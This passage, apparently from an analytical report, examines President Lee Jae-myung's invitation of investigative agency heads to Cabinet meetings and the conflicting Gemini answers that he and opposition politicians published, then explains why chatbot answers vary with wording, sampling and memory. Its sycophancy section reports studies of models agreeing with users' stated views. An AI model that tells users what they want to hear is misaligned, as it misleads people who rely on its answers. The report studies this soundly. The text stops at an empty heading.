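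It doesn't, because it sets a priority without naming a suspect. Lee came closer to doing so on 27 October, when he addressed the heads of the police, the coast guard and the two new agencies. According to Pressian, he asked them to deal quickly and strictly with cases that the public had doubts about, cases that had done people great harm, and cases whose handling could deter others, but he named none. He also quoted the Korean saying that people with money are innocent and people without it are guilty, and said that power, fame, expensive lawyers and political allegiance must never affect a case. These instructions are impartial, but an agency head asked to act quickly on cases the public has doubts about will probably think of particular ones.

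Lee and Sung promised not to give orders, but this did not answer People's Solidarity's main point, that attendance causes pressure even without orders. However, much of this pressure would remain if Kim Ji-yong stayed away, because Lee appointed him and the government decides how many staff he gets. Weekly attendance adds contact with people he may have to investigate, but nobody in the dispute offered evidence of how much difference that makes.

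### Going around the ministers

According to HuffPost Korea, Hwang wrote on Facebook on 7 October that adding the agency heads to Cabinet meetings, which their ministers already attend, could undermine the constitutional principle that ministries control their agencies. Hwang wrote that it could also give the impression that the president runs the investigators himself.

If the president complains about an investigation, a minister who stands between him and the investigators can pass on the general policy but not the complaint. The minister is also easier to hold responsible, since the National Assembly can recommend that the president dismiss a minister. But this protection depends on the minister's character. The president chooses ministers, often from his own party, so a minister might pass on an improper request instead of blocking it.

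Sung answered that the government uses Cabinet meetings to solve practical problems, many of which involve several ministries and conflicting interests. All agencies under ministries therefore attend, and he saw the new ones as ordinary members of the government. This is a sensible reason to invite the SCIA's chief when the Cabinet discusses a problem that the police and the coast guard also have to work on, such as drug trafficking, but a weaker reason to invite the chief every week, whatever the agenda.

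The agencies can also coordinate without the president. On 30 October, Kim visited Lee Jeong-hyeon, the acting head of the Prosecution Service, to discuss cooperation between investigators and prosecutors. Reporters asked about the rules that reduce penalties for companies that confess to price-fixing, on which the two agencies differed somewhat. According to Pressian, Kim said only that they had agreed to work well together.

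### The charges against Lee

The PPP's objection concerned Lee's own criminal cases. Its chief spokesman, Park Choong-kwon, said on 7 October that the Prosecution Service might soon have to make decisions about them. He asked whether it could look innocent for Lee to call the officials in charge to a Cabinet meeting and sit face to face with them. Segye Ilbo reported that the opposition feared that investigations would come under pressure and that prosecutors would withdraw the charges.

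Yoo made a similar accusation on 21 October, in a Facebook post that also attacked Lee for consulting Gemini. *李대통령 '제미나이' 인용 SNS에…유승민 "정상 아니다"* (이, 2026) reports that he blamed Lee's behaviour on an obsession with having his charges or trials cancelled. Yoo thought cancelling them would achieve nothing, because the authorities would investigate, charge and try Lee again after a change of government and parliament. He advised Lee to give up the idea, concentrate on governing until the end of his term, and leave his fate afterwards to the law and public opinion.

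Charging Lee again could be harder than Yoo suggested. Article 329 of the Criminal Procedure Act has long allowed prosecutors to refile withdrawn charges only if they find important new evidence. A withdrawal could therefore protect Lee permanently, which makes the prosecutor general's independence more important.

Lee's promise not to direct individual cases covers his own cases, and Sung said the government would protect the independence of charging decisions. The reports of their remarks mention no extra safeguard for Lee's trials, such as keeping the prosecutor general out of Cabinet meetings until the trials end. That would be a small concession for Lee, and it would answer Park's question about how the meetings look.

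It would do less to limit Lee's actual influence, because a president who wanted to send prosecutors a message about his trials could already do so through the justice minister. The objection also applies much more to the Prosecution Service than to the SCIA, which did not inherit the charges against Lee. Even so, Kim Ji-yong's attendance attracted most of the attention after 20 October.

### Whether the old custom kept prosecutors neutral

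Yoo wrote that earlier governments, even the military dictatorships, had kept these officials out of Cabinet meetings to protect their independence. Hwang wrote that it was hard to find any government, including the authoritarian ones, that regularly had the heads of the prosecutors and the police sit in.

On 27 October Lee questioned whether the custom had worked, saying that investigators had not stayed neutral during the period when they did not attend. He said that people who live with something abnormal for a long time start to mistake it for normal.

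Yang Bu-nam, a DPK lawmaker, had made the same argument in parliament the day before. 라 quotes him as saying that the prosecution service had never sat in on a Cabinet meeting in 78 years, yet had failed to protect its independence and had ceased to exist as a result. In his view, independence depends on how much the president and the agency heads respect it, and on laws and institutions that guarantee it.

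Yang overlooked the acting prosecutor general's attendance in the old office's last months, but that hardly affects his argument, because people had been complaining about politically motivated prosecutors long before then.

In the past, staying away from Cabinet meetings was not enough to keep prosecutors neutral, but they might have been less neutral if they had met the president every week. The effect of attendance is hard to judge because South Korea has less than a year of it to compare with the decades before, and the agencies were completely reorganised during that time.

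Yoo's example of the dictatorships also does little to support the critics' case. Military governments had plenty of other ways to control prosecutors, so their respect for this custom is weak evidence that it protected anyone. The example arguably supports Lee's view that the custom was mostly for show.

If independence depends partly on the president's attitude, as Yang's standard holds, a future president with a worse attitude could use the same weekly meetings to undermine it. The old custom was at least a small obstacle to that, whatever the president's intentions.

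The two sides also disagreed about the status of the prosecution service. 곽 (2026), in *李대통령 "한달에 1번쯤은 오시라"…4번 다 간 중수청장*, connects Lee's policy to a view common in the DPK camp that the prosecutors' office had always been an ordinary agency under the justice ministry. On that view, inviting its head removes a privilege that prosecutors had claimed for themselves. The critics thought prosecutors needed to keep their distance because of the work they do, whatever their rank in the government.

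### Whether open meetings are safer

Lee also argued that attendance makes abuse less likely. On 27 October he asked whether Cabinet members would really use a public meeting to request private favours from investigators or give them improper orders. He said it was better to share the government's goals there than separately, which he thought would be stranger.

Lee Hae-sik, another DPK lawmaker, supported this with two cases from conservative governments: outside pressure over a search in the Sewol ferry disaster investigation, under President Park Geun-hye, and interference in the investigation of a young marine's death on duty, under President Yoon. He took the new policy to mean that presidents should no longer direct investigations in private.

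The argument is persuasive for the part of the meeting that Lee broadcasts, because a president who asked an investigator on live television to spare a friend would create evidence against himself. It is less persuasive for the closed session that follows, although an improper order there would still have many witnesses.

Public Cabinet meetings do not prevent the president from contacting agency heads privately. The two cases that Lee Hae-sik cited involved pressure outside Cabinet meetings, so attending them would not have stopped it. The ban on presidential instructions to the Corruption Investigation Office addresses private pressure more directly, but in the reported debate neither President Lee nor the DPK lawmakers suggested a similar rule for the SCIA or the Prosecution Service.

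### The parliamentary audit of 26 October

National Assembly committees question government bodies in an audit every autumn. On 26 October, the committee responsible for the interior ministry questioned Kim Ji-yong, one week after he received his letter of appointment. Kim opened by promising that the SCIA would use its powers strictly, on the basis of political neutrality, fairness and proper procedure.

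The PPP members focused on Kim's attendance at the Cabinet meeting. Kwon Young-jin cited a People's Solidarity statement that attendance puts political pressure on investigators, and asked Kim whether he should stay away if the public was worried. The question was harder to dismiss as partisan because Kwon, a conservative lawmaker, was relying on a progressive group.

His colleague Park Sang-woong asked whether three earlier presidents from Lee's liberal camp, Kim Dae-jung, Roh Moo-hyun and Moon Jae-in, had ever had the prosecutor general sit in. He also asked who had contacted Kim with the invitation, and Kim replied that he had consulted the interior ministry.

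Park then asked whether Kim had ever objected. He argued that a man responsible for directing serious investigations across the country should have told the government it would be better for him not to come. Kim said he was well aware of the public's concerns and had raised them when he consulted the ministry.

That was only a partial answer, because an official can pass on other people's concerns without sharing them. 라 does not quote Kim as saying that he had opposed the invitation, or report how the ministry responded. Kim also attended the next day's Cabinet meeting, so the concerns he had passed on evidently did not change the arrangement.

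The DPK members asked about the law instead. Chae Hyun-il cited the constitution, the Government Organization Act and the Cabinet Meeting Regulation, and asked whether it was illegal for the head of a central agency to attend. Kim answered that it was not. The PPP members had wanted to know whether he thought his attendance was wise, and he said very little about that.

Kim was more definite about the meetings, telling the committee he was confident that he would not answer even if the president asked him about a specific case, the news agency Newspim reported. His statement adds to Lee's promise a public commitment from the official who would have to resist. Keeping that commitment could be awkward, since Kim would have to stand before the whole Cabinet and refuse the president who appointed him. If the question came in a closed session, the public might never learn how he had answered.

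### Attendance after 20 October

Lee softened his position the day after the audit, saying Kim could come about once a month. He cited the SCIA's lack of staff and unfinished facilities, and added that agency heads could also come even if he told them not to.

This was close to what People's Solidarity had asked for, although the group wanted Lee to choose meetings by need, whereas he left the choice to the agency heads. On 30 October, reporters asked Kim whether he would keep attending, and he said he would look into it.

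Kim nevertheless sat in again on 3 and 10 November. By then he had attended all four Cabinet meetings held since his appointment, and Kwak remarked that none of the heads of investigating agencies had used Lee's permission to stay away. Asked on 10 November about his attendance, Kim said it was necessary in some respects.

Kim's reasons for attending can only be guessed. He may reasonably have worried that staying away would look like a protest after the president had defended his seat so publicly. He may also have found the meetings useful, because he was building an agency with a third of its posts empty. On 10 November, Lee asked him how recruitment was going. According to 이데일리's *국무회의 4주 연속 참석 김지용…李 질문에 "중수청 인력 내년 2월 충원"* (2026), Kim replied that the agency would fill its posts in February 2027 and reported on its plans for facilities.

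That exchange concerned administration, not a case, so it fits Lee's description of the meetings. It also shows how much the agency needs from the government, which is one source of the pressure that People's Solidarity described. The interior minister could presumably have answered the same question.

Kim Jong-cheol, the acting police chief and by then Lee's nominee for the permanent post, gave reporters a fuller written defence of his own attendance on 9 November. He said he needed to attend to share the government's direction and cooperate with ministries, and that the police also prevent crime, reduce traffic accidents and respond to disasters. He added that none of the several Cabinet meetings he had attended had dealt with a specific case.

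His statement is useful because he was in the room, although a nominee for promotion was unlikely to contradict the president. The variety of police work he cited is a good reason for a police chief to attend, but it does not apply to the SCIA or the Prosecution Service, which have no traffic or disaster duties.

Kim Ji-yong had attended a run of Cabinet meetings but missed one in mid-November, while Lee was abroad. He returned on 24 November, two weeks after his previous appearance and after Lee had come home, 이데일리 reported. If he attends to coordinate with ministries, he has as much reason to come when the prime minister chairs the meeting as when Lee does. But he may have had other work that week, and Lee had told him he could skip meetings.

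By 24 November, Kim had attended five Cabinet meetings in six weeks, well above the one a month Lee had suggested. News outlets do not seem to have reported any later appearance by 5 December, and no pollster appears to have published a survey on whether South Koreans want Kim at the meetings. HuffPost Korea reported in early October that disapproval of Lee had reached a record 61.4 percent in a Jowon C&I poll, but that figure covers Lee's whole presidency and predates Kim's appointment.

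## The opposite answers others got from Gemini

Opposition politicians began publishing their own Gemini answers within hours of Lee's post on 21 October. By 13:36, 이데일리 had reported that PPP lawmaker Na Kyung-won had asked Gemini a question and received the opposite answer. Two days later, Yi listed five politicians who had cited Gemini's answers against the president, three on Cabinet attendance and two on Lee's criminal trials.

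| Politician | Question, as far as known | Answer, as reported | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Na Kyung-won, PPP lawmaker | Unknown | The president's supervision could threaten the neutrality of investigations | Shared publicly, 21 October |
| Kim Jae-won, member of the PPP's Supreme Council | Could attendance undermine confidence in the neutrality of investigations? | It could create the impression that investigators' independence was compromised | PPP leadership meeting, 22 October |
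| Yoon Sang-hyun, PPP lawmaker | Something about the SCIA chief's attendance; wording unknown | Regular attendance is inappropriate | Parliamentary audit, 22 October |
| Jang Dong-hyeok, PPP leader | What should be done about Lee's trials? | "Of course they should resume" | PPP leadership meeting, 22 October |
| Han Dong-hoon, independent lawmaker and former justice minister | Unknown | Lee will ultimately have to stand trial | Shared publicly by 23 October |

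### The answers about Cabinet attendance

According to Seoul Shinmun's *野 최고위 등장한 제미나이 "나는 통치 행위 대신 못 해"* (2026), Kim Jae-won asked Gemini at the leadership meeting about the agency heads' attendance at Cabinet meetings and let his colleagues hear the answer. Gemini's voice replied that an AI could not take over acts of governing. This was a comment on Lee's use of a chatbot and did not address who should attend Cabinet meetings.

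The part about attendance comes from Yi, who reports that Gemini warned of a perception of compromised independence. Haberler's *Güney Kore'de muhalefet, Devlet Başkanı Lee'nin Gemini'ye danışmasını eleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report, says Kim relayed a warning about political interference. Interference is a more serious claim, because investigators can look compromised without it.

Kim's question, as Yi reports it, mentioned only one possible harm and asked only whether it could happen, so it would be hard to answer no. Lee could accept that attendance might damage confidence in the SCIA and still think coordination between agencies was worth the risk.

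Na's answer has a different weakness. As Yi describes it, the answer was a warning about presidential supervision, which Lee would keep even if the agency heads didn't attend Cabinet meetings. It therefore supports limiting the president's authority over investigators, which would require changing the law.

Of the three answers, only Yoon's judged attendance itself. 이데일리 reports that Gemini came up on 22 October during the National Assembly Legislation and Judiciary Committee's audit of the Prosecution Service, and its headline quotes an answer calling attendance inappropriate. This is presumably the audit at which Yoon spoke. Yi's version includes the word "regular", which leaves room for the kind of occasional visits People's Solidarity was willing to accept.

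None of these answers, as reported, stated that the invitations were illegal. Lee's answer mainly covered what the president may do, while the opposition's mainly covered what might go wrong if he did it. Both can be true, so "opposite" slightly overstates the conflict. The main conflict was over the critics' motives and reasoning. The answer Lee posted treated their objection as sophistry and a dangerous idea, while the answers his opponents cited treated it as a reasonable concern.

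### The answers about Lee's trials

Lee Ki-in of the Reform Party was early to link Gemini to the president's trials. iNews24 reported on the afternoon of 21 October that he had told the president to ask Gemini whether the president himself should stand trial, and questioned whether the president would be confident enough to copy and post that answer too.

Jang put a similar question to Gemini and announced the result at the PPP leadership meeting the next morning. According to iNews24, he said he had asked what should be done about Lee's trials and Gemini had replied that they should of course resume. He added that the public wanted only one answer, that the trials resume. The report gives his spoken summary but not the text of the reply, so the "of course" may come from Gemini or from Jang.

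Han's answer was weaker than Jang's, which was that the trials should restart. Han's was that the president will ultimately have to stand trial. That could happen after he leaves office, so someone who supports the current suspension could agree with it. Han also said that the president must not direct investigations or indictments "even if you brought in Gemini's grandfather", which meant that no AI answer could change his mind on that point, but he still shared one about the trials.

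Neither answer shows whether the claim in Lee's post was correct. Whether agency heads may sit in on Cabinet meetings depends on the Government Organization Act and the Cabinet Meeting Regulation. Whether a court may try a sitting president depends mainly on Article 84 of the constitution, which protects presidents from criminal prosecution while in office except for insurrection and treason. Lawyers disagree about whether that protection also stops trials that began before the president took office. The two questions are separate, so someone could think that Article 84 does not stop Lee's trials and still think that he may invite whomever he likes to Cabinet meetings.

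The trials also involve issues unrelated to the Cabinet. In one, an election-law case, the Supreme Court overturned Lee's acquittal and sent the case back to the lower court on the basis that he was guilty. On 14 November, Han argued that this left no possibility of an acquittal, while DPK lawmaker Choi Min-hee called the ruling rigged, according to iNews24's *한동훈 "우기면 추해"⋯최민희와 '李대통령·尹 재판' 놓고 SNS 설전* (2026). They disagreed about how final the ruling was, which a chatbot's opinion on Cabinet attendance does not address.

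Jang and Han could still use these answers to accuse Lee of inconsistency. If he treats Gemini as an authority when its answers support him, they can ask why he ignores its answers about his trials. That is a fair criticism of how Lee chooses evidence, but it is no reason to think the Cabinet policy is wrong.

### HuffPost Korea's repeated question

Kim Dae-chul, a reporter for HuffPost Korea, ran the most informative test. On 21 October he asked Gemini how one should view the two agency heads' sitting in on Cabinet meetings, based on the constitution and the Government Organization Act. His question named the relevant law and did not suggest an answer.

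The first reply said supporters could argue that attendance was desirable, given the Government Organization Act and the principle that a government should be accountable for its administration. It said opponents could argue that attendance might damage the political neutrality and independence of investigation and prosecution. HuffPost Korea does not report that the reply favored either side.

Kim then restarted Gemini and asked the same question. This time the reply described attendance as a dangerous breakdown of the boundary between a governing body and judicial or investigative bodies, and said it could become an indirect route for command and control. It concluded that "from Gemini's perspective" the SCIA chief's attendance was close to a *dokso johang* ("toxic clause"), the Korean term for a harmful provision in a contract or law. It said attendance disabled the SCIA's political independence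 under the plausible label of "efficiency and communication".

Like the reply Lee received, the second reply used loaded language and presented a political judgement as if it followed from the question. The reporter had asked about the constitution and the Act, but the passages he quotes from the second reply mention neither. A reader who received only that reply would not have known that Gemini had presented both sides fairly shortly before.

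Gemini gave the reporter no verdict the first time and a hostile one the second time, though the question was the same. That is enough to show that its verdict was unstable even when the wording didn't change. Neither reply agreed with the one Lee posted. The complete reversal, from calling exclusion unconstitutional to calling attendance toxic, appears only when Gemini's second reply to the reporter is compared with the one Lee posted, and Lee's question is unknown.

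Two attempts also cannot show how often Gemini gives each kind of reply. If half of all replies to the reporter's question supported Lee, there would still be a one in four chance that neither of two independent attempts produced a supportive one. If three quarters supported him, the chance would be about 6 percent. Estimating the proportions with any confidence would take dozens of attempts.

HuffPost Korea also left out details needed to repeat the test: the version of Gemini, whether web search was on, whether the reporter was logged in, and whether restarting meant a new conversation with nothing carried over. The article quotes only parts of the replies, so the full second reply may have been more balanced than the excerpts suggest. The reporter also used only one question. Comparing a neutral version with one favouring Lee and one favouring his critics would have shown how much the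 wording mattered.

### The Chosun Ilbo's question

Guancha's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026) reported a smaller test by the conservative newspaper Chosun Ilbo, which asked Gemini whether it was right for the heads of investigative bodies, such as the Prosecution Service and the SCIA, to sit in on Cabinet meetings. Gemini replied that this was uncommon under the rules for Cabinet meetings and that, in principle, these officials do not sit in.

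The reply is partly right. The two officials are not on the standing list in Article 8(1) of the Cabinet Meeting Regulation, and their attendance was uncommon. According to the Chosun Ilbo report, the prosecutor general never sat in during the 25 years from 2000, and the police chief did so only three times. But the quoted reply omits the chair's power to invite others, so a reader could easily conclude that Lee was breaking the rules.

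Lee's answer made the opposite error by presenting the power to invite agency heads as a guarantee that they may attend. Readers need the text of Article 8 to see that both descriptions are misleading.

박 reports that in the defence Cheong Wa Dae, the presidential office, gave on 22 October, Lee's public relations secretary, Sung Ki-hong, called the relevant provisions a clear fact that anyone could confirm even by asking an AI. That may be true of the president's general power of supervision. But two people who asked Gemini about the attendance rule received noticeably different accounts of who normally attends, so someone checking it this way could have come away with either version.

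The Chosun Ilbo test has the same limits as HuffPost Korea's and is smaller, with one question and one reported reply. The question is also not entirely neutral, because it calls both agencies investigative bodies although the Prosecution Service no longer investigates. That description may have steered the reply toward the critics' main worry. No outlet appears to have published a similar test of another company's chatbot, so it is unclear whether other chatbots' answers would have varied as much.

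Lee had some reason to expect unreliable answers. According to the Chosun Ilbo report, he met Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, at Cheong Wa Dae in April and told him that Gemini's replies sometimes did not address the question.

### Whether Lee's question was biased

Na accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". The answer Lee posted offers some support for this. It mostly rebuts the people who wanted the agency heads excluded, and even puts their position in quotation marks before calling it a plain contradiction, as 이 and colleagues show. A chatbot is more likely to write that way if the user has described the opponents' argument or asked for a response to it. A simple question about who may attend would more likely produce a list of rules.

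The second reply HuffPost Korea got from Gemini is evidence against her charge. The reporter asked a neutral question, yet the reply was about as one-sided as the one Lee got. Harsh wording therefore does not prove that the person asking wanted it. Lee could have asked an even-handed question and happened to get a combative answer that suited him.

The evidence slightly supports Na, because neither HuffPost Korea's neutral question nor the Chosun Ilbo's question produced an answer like Lee's. The support is weak, since there are only three replies in total and the settings may have differed from Lee's. Lee could settle the matter by publishing his question.

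Na could be asked to do the same. The reports of her post do not give her question, so readers cannot tell whether it was fairer than Lee's. Yoon's and Han's questions are also unknown, and Kim Jae-won's wording favoured his party's position. Anyone who distrusts Lee's answer because of a missing or slanted question has the same reason to distrust theirs.

Both sides may also have published only the answers they liked. Nobody has said how many times Lee or the opposition politicians asked Gemini before posting. If only one reply in three supported a politician's view, three independent attempts would produce at least one supportive reply about 70 percent of the time. The three opposition answers about attendance therefore do not amount to three independent opinions against Lee, and a dozen more answers from his supporters would not have shown that he was right.

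## Why a chatbot's answer changes with the question

Gemini can give two people opposite answers about Cabinet attendance even if both use it honestly. It generates its words partly at random, and the odds of each word depend on all the text it receives, including the question, anything the user pastes in and sometimes earlier conversations. When HuffPost Korea asked the same question twice and got two different replies, randomness was probably the main cause. The politicians may also have received different answers because they asked different questions, but Lee and most of his critics have not published what they asked.

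### How a prompt becomes an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. It produces an answer in a loop:

1. The chatbot assembles the text the model will read. This includes the company's own instructions and the user's question, and can include earlier messages, stored notes about the user and web pages the chatbot has just found.
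2. The model calculates a score for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next.
3. The software converts the scores into probabilities and picks one word, partly at random. This is sampling.
4. The software adds that word to the text and goes back to step 2, until the answer is complete.

A chatbot generates each word from the text so far, including its own earlier words, so an early choice can determine the rest of the answer. A reply that opens by calling the critics' position "sophistry" will most likely go on to list reasons to condemn it, while one that opens with "Opinions differ" will most likely summarize both sides. Many current models also write out their reasoning before the visible answer, and an early choice in that reasoning, which the user may not see, can have the same effect.

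The usual formula for step 3 is:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / sum_j exp(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of option i and p_i is its probability. The sum in the denominator covers all the options, so the probabilities add up to 100%. T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours high scores.

Suppose Gemini has written "Inviting the agency heads is" and only two words can follow, "lawful" with a score of 2 and "improper" with a score of 1. At T = 1, exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the probability of "lawful" is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. If a leading question reversed the two scores, that probability would fall to 27%.

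| Question | Temperature | "Lawful" | "Improper" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| Original | 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| Leading | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Leading | 0.5 | 12% | 88% |

A lower temperature makes repeated answers more alike, but it does not protect against a leading question. In this example it increases the effect of the leading question, which lowers the chance of "lawful" by 46 percentage points at T = 1 and by 76 points at T = 0.5. A user who gets the same answer ten times in a row may therefore have learned only how Gemini responds to that wording.

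These scores are invented, and a real model writes its verdict by making hundreds of choices, each among thousands of possible words. Experiments are needed to measure how much a question's wording changes real models' answers.

### Leading questions

*FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested leading questions with random sampling switched off, so that only the wording could change the answer. The study collected 756 situations from law, finance, medicine and robotics, and tested nine openly available models, including three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, on the written ones.

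In one legal example, a person wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed, and does not know which office to name in the claim. The facts are the same in every version of the question. The neutral version is which of four legal categories the problem falls under. A leading version suggests either the correct category, "courts", or a wrong one, such as "consumer".

On multiple-choice questions, the models were right 55 to 62% of the time with neutral wording. They were right 70 to 90% of the time when the question favoured the correct answer, and 48 to 62% when it favoured a wrong one. The best model got every version of the question right for only 35% of the situations. Naming a wrong option in the question lowered accuracy much more than adding a misleading reason to a neutral question.

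These models are much smaller than the ones behind most chatbots, and larger models in the same families resisted misleading wording better. The figures may therefore overstate the problem for Gemini.

For *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including a lightweight version of Gemini called Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, about ten disputed political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They scored the answers on a five-point scale. In one test they changed only the loaded terms, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". In another they built a political assumption into the question, such as that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. They ran each of these prompts five times.

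Changing the terms moved the answers by 0.74 points on average, and changing the assumptions moved them by 1.14. But in multiple-choice tests, a loaded term moved Gemini from one side of an issue to the other in less than 1% of matched pairs, compared with 24% for the seven open models.

Assumptions had a stronger effect when the models wrote freely. Opposing assumptions moved the free-text answers of the three commercial models (Gemini, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna) by 0.70 to 1.79 points. Some of that movement may come from a model discussing the assumption it was given. Still, Lee and his critics used the free-text format, and it is natural for a political question to include a few sentences describing the other side's position.

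Na Kyung-won's charge that Lee asked a biased question is therefore plausible. If the wording did sway Gemini's answer, the prompt probably contained an assumption or an argument, not just one loaded word. Both experiments were in English, so the effects in Korean could be larger or smaller.

### Pasted text, memory, web search and model versions

Pasted text can change a chatbot's answer even if the user adds it only for background. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 disputed issues, then added a short argument against each model's first answer. GPT-5's first answer was that demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring, but it reversed that answer when given a brief counterargument. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its position on five issues after an opposing argument, and on seven after short arguments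 for both sides.

A politician who pastes in a critic's statement and asks whether it is right could therefore get a different answer from one who asks only about the law. But in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of the methods the researchers tried changed the model's position.

One of those methods was to change the language. On disputes between countries with different languages, the models' positions reversed between the two languages in 36.7% of cases. This does not explain why Lee and his critics got different answers, since they presumably all asked in Korean. But a foreign reader who repeats their questions in English may get a different answer.

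Earlier messages in a chat work like pasted text, because the chatbot sends them to the model with a new question. A question about Cabinet attendance at the end of a long chat about rebutting the PPP is therefore a different prompt from the same question in a new chat. Some chatbots, including Gemini, can also draw on past chats or saved information about the user, depending on the settings.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested a simple version of this by telling the models the user's politics. GPT-6 Luna's answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.68 points on the five-point scale, and Claude Haiku 5.5's by 0.61. The researchers left Gemini out of this comparison because it gave usable ratings for only 59% of the prompts. They did not test stored memory or long conversations, which could have larger effects.

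Web search adds text that the user did not choose to the chatbot's input. On 21 October, a search about the SCIA chief would have found news stories quoting both camps, and the balance between them could have changed from hour to hour. Na published her answer after Lee had posted his, so if her version of Gemini searched the web, the results could have included reports of Lee's answer.

The model can also change while its name stays the same. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested how well models apply legal rules with nested exceptions. On one set of rules, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 89.7% of the time in March and 98.5% in April. A change over several weeks cannot explain why Korean users got different answers on the same day, but they may have used different versions of Gemini, since Google offers more than one at a time.

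### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view its user appears to hold. It overlaps with the effect of a leading question, and the two are hard to tell apart in practice. A model can give a wrong answer because it reasons from a false assumption in the question, or because its training rewarded agreement with users.

That training usually starts with people choosing the better of two answers to the same question. The company trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the chatbot's model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot's model learns to agree with users.

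A slight preference among raters for agreeable answers can make a model much more likely to agree. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer 55% of the time, and the model starts out agreeing and disagreeing equally often. A standard method converts the raters' preference into a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. In theory, full training then multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by exp(0.2/β), where β controls how close the model must stay to its starting point. With β = 0.1, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, so the model agrees about 88% of the time. Real training also rewards accuracy and other qualities, which can reduce this effect.

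Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in 2023, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. All five chatbots they tested were sycophantic, and the people whose ratings they analysed were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. The same year, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* reported that Google's PaLM models became more sycophantic as they grew larger and as Google trained them to follow instructions, so ratings may not be the only cause. Extra training on artificial examples made the models less sycophantic.

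By 2026, sycophancy was less obvious in new models but had not gone away. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) had 106 models answer yes or no to questions about 20 everyday choices, such as what to name a cat. Adding a statement such as "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether Luna was the better name raised agreement by an average of 24 percentage points. Agreement rose in 105 of the 106 models.

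The exact phrasing mattered a great deal, as Gemini 3.6 Flash shows:

| Wording | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?" | 25% |
| "Luna is the better choice, right?" | 4% |
| "Luna is the better choice, maybe?" | 44% |

Gemini 3.6 Flash thus agreed when the user sounded hesitant, but not when the user obviously wanted confirmation. A president who writes "the critics are wrong, right?" might get less agreement than one who sounds unsure. This is a guess, because the test asked about choosing a cat's name, which is not a legal question, and required a yes or no instead of a long written reply.

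Parikh also tested open models at successive stages of their training. In one, OLMo 3.1 32B, the effect of stating a preference rose from 19 to 42 points during the stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This is more direct evidence that such training can increase sycophancy, though Google may train Gemini differently.

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) gives the most detailed figures for Gemini. Keough used 350 prompts designed to invite agreement or flattery and scored 8,830 answers from eight versions of Gemini on a scale from 1 (neutral) to 5 (very sycophantic). Without special instructions, the average score rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 2.01 for Gemini 3.0. When Keough told the models to put truth ahead of agreement and challenge false premises, the overall average fell from 2.21 to 1.16.

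Gemini 3.0 Pro did most of the scoring, and the five people who checked a sample included Keough and members of his family, so the exact scores are doubtful. But the drop after a simple instruction is large enough to make the instruction worth trying, since the user only has to add one sentence.

Sycophancy could have shaped the answer Lee posted if his prompt revealed his view. It is a poor explanation for the hostile reply HuffPost Korea received, because the reporter's question took no side.

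### Asking the same question again

Some variation remains in practice even at a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness because the software then always picks the word with the highest score. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 disputes from American appeals courts in which the judges had disagreed, and asked three models 20 times each which side should win, using identical text and a temperature of zero.

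Gemini 1.5 changed sides at least once on 50.4% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Claude 3.5 on 10.6%. A legal expert compared pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in how much weight they gave each argument. The quality of the argument is therefore a poor way to judge a chatbot's legal answer, because the chatbot may argue the opposite just as well.

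The remaining variation may come from rounding. Computers can get slightly different totals when they add the same numbers in a different order or on different hardware, which can change the word a model picks when two words have almost equal scores. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found a related effect when it ran one open model through two hosting services with the same prompt and no random sampling. The services returned the same verdict in 217 of 279 cases.

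Those American cases were unusually hard, and the models are now old. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested the more recent Gemini 3.5 Flash on 30 questions about contracts, with twelve answers to each. Gemini gave the same answer all twelve times on 25 questions, but four of those consistent answers were wrong.

A chatbot's answers probably vary more when a question asks for a judgement than when it asks for a fact. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) put 44 questions about a scientific paper to a DeepSeek model eight times. On a text-similarity scale where 1 is the most similar, answers to factual questions averaged 0.92, while answers that had to explain or justify something averaged 0.55. If Gemini follows this pattern, it should be fairly consistent when asked who chairs a Cabinet meeting and less consistent when asked whether the SCIA chief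 ought to attend.

### How accurate chatbots are on Korean law

Gemini does well on some law exams, but chatbots are commonly weak at citing the right provision. On the Greek bar exam questions in *GreekBarBench* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, with 8.4 against a pass mark of 6. Every model did worst at citing the correct articles. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) placed Gemini 2.5 Pro closest to human level on Indian law exams and reported that several models failed to cite authorities properly.

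There is less evidence on Korean law. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that language models show promise with Korean legal texts, but that producing answers a reader can trace to a source and verify remains a challenge. It gives no accuracy rate that would apply to a question about Cabinet meetings. Laws on the new agencies are also hard for any model, because the SCIA law dates from March 2026 and a model trained on older text would need a web search to find it.

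The answer Lee posted wrongly cited Article 12(4), which fits the pattern in the Greek results. Even a model with a high average score on Korean law could have made that mistake.

### Why one posted answer is weak evidence

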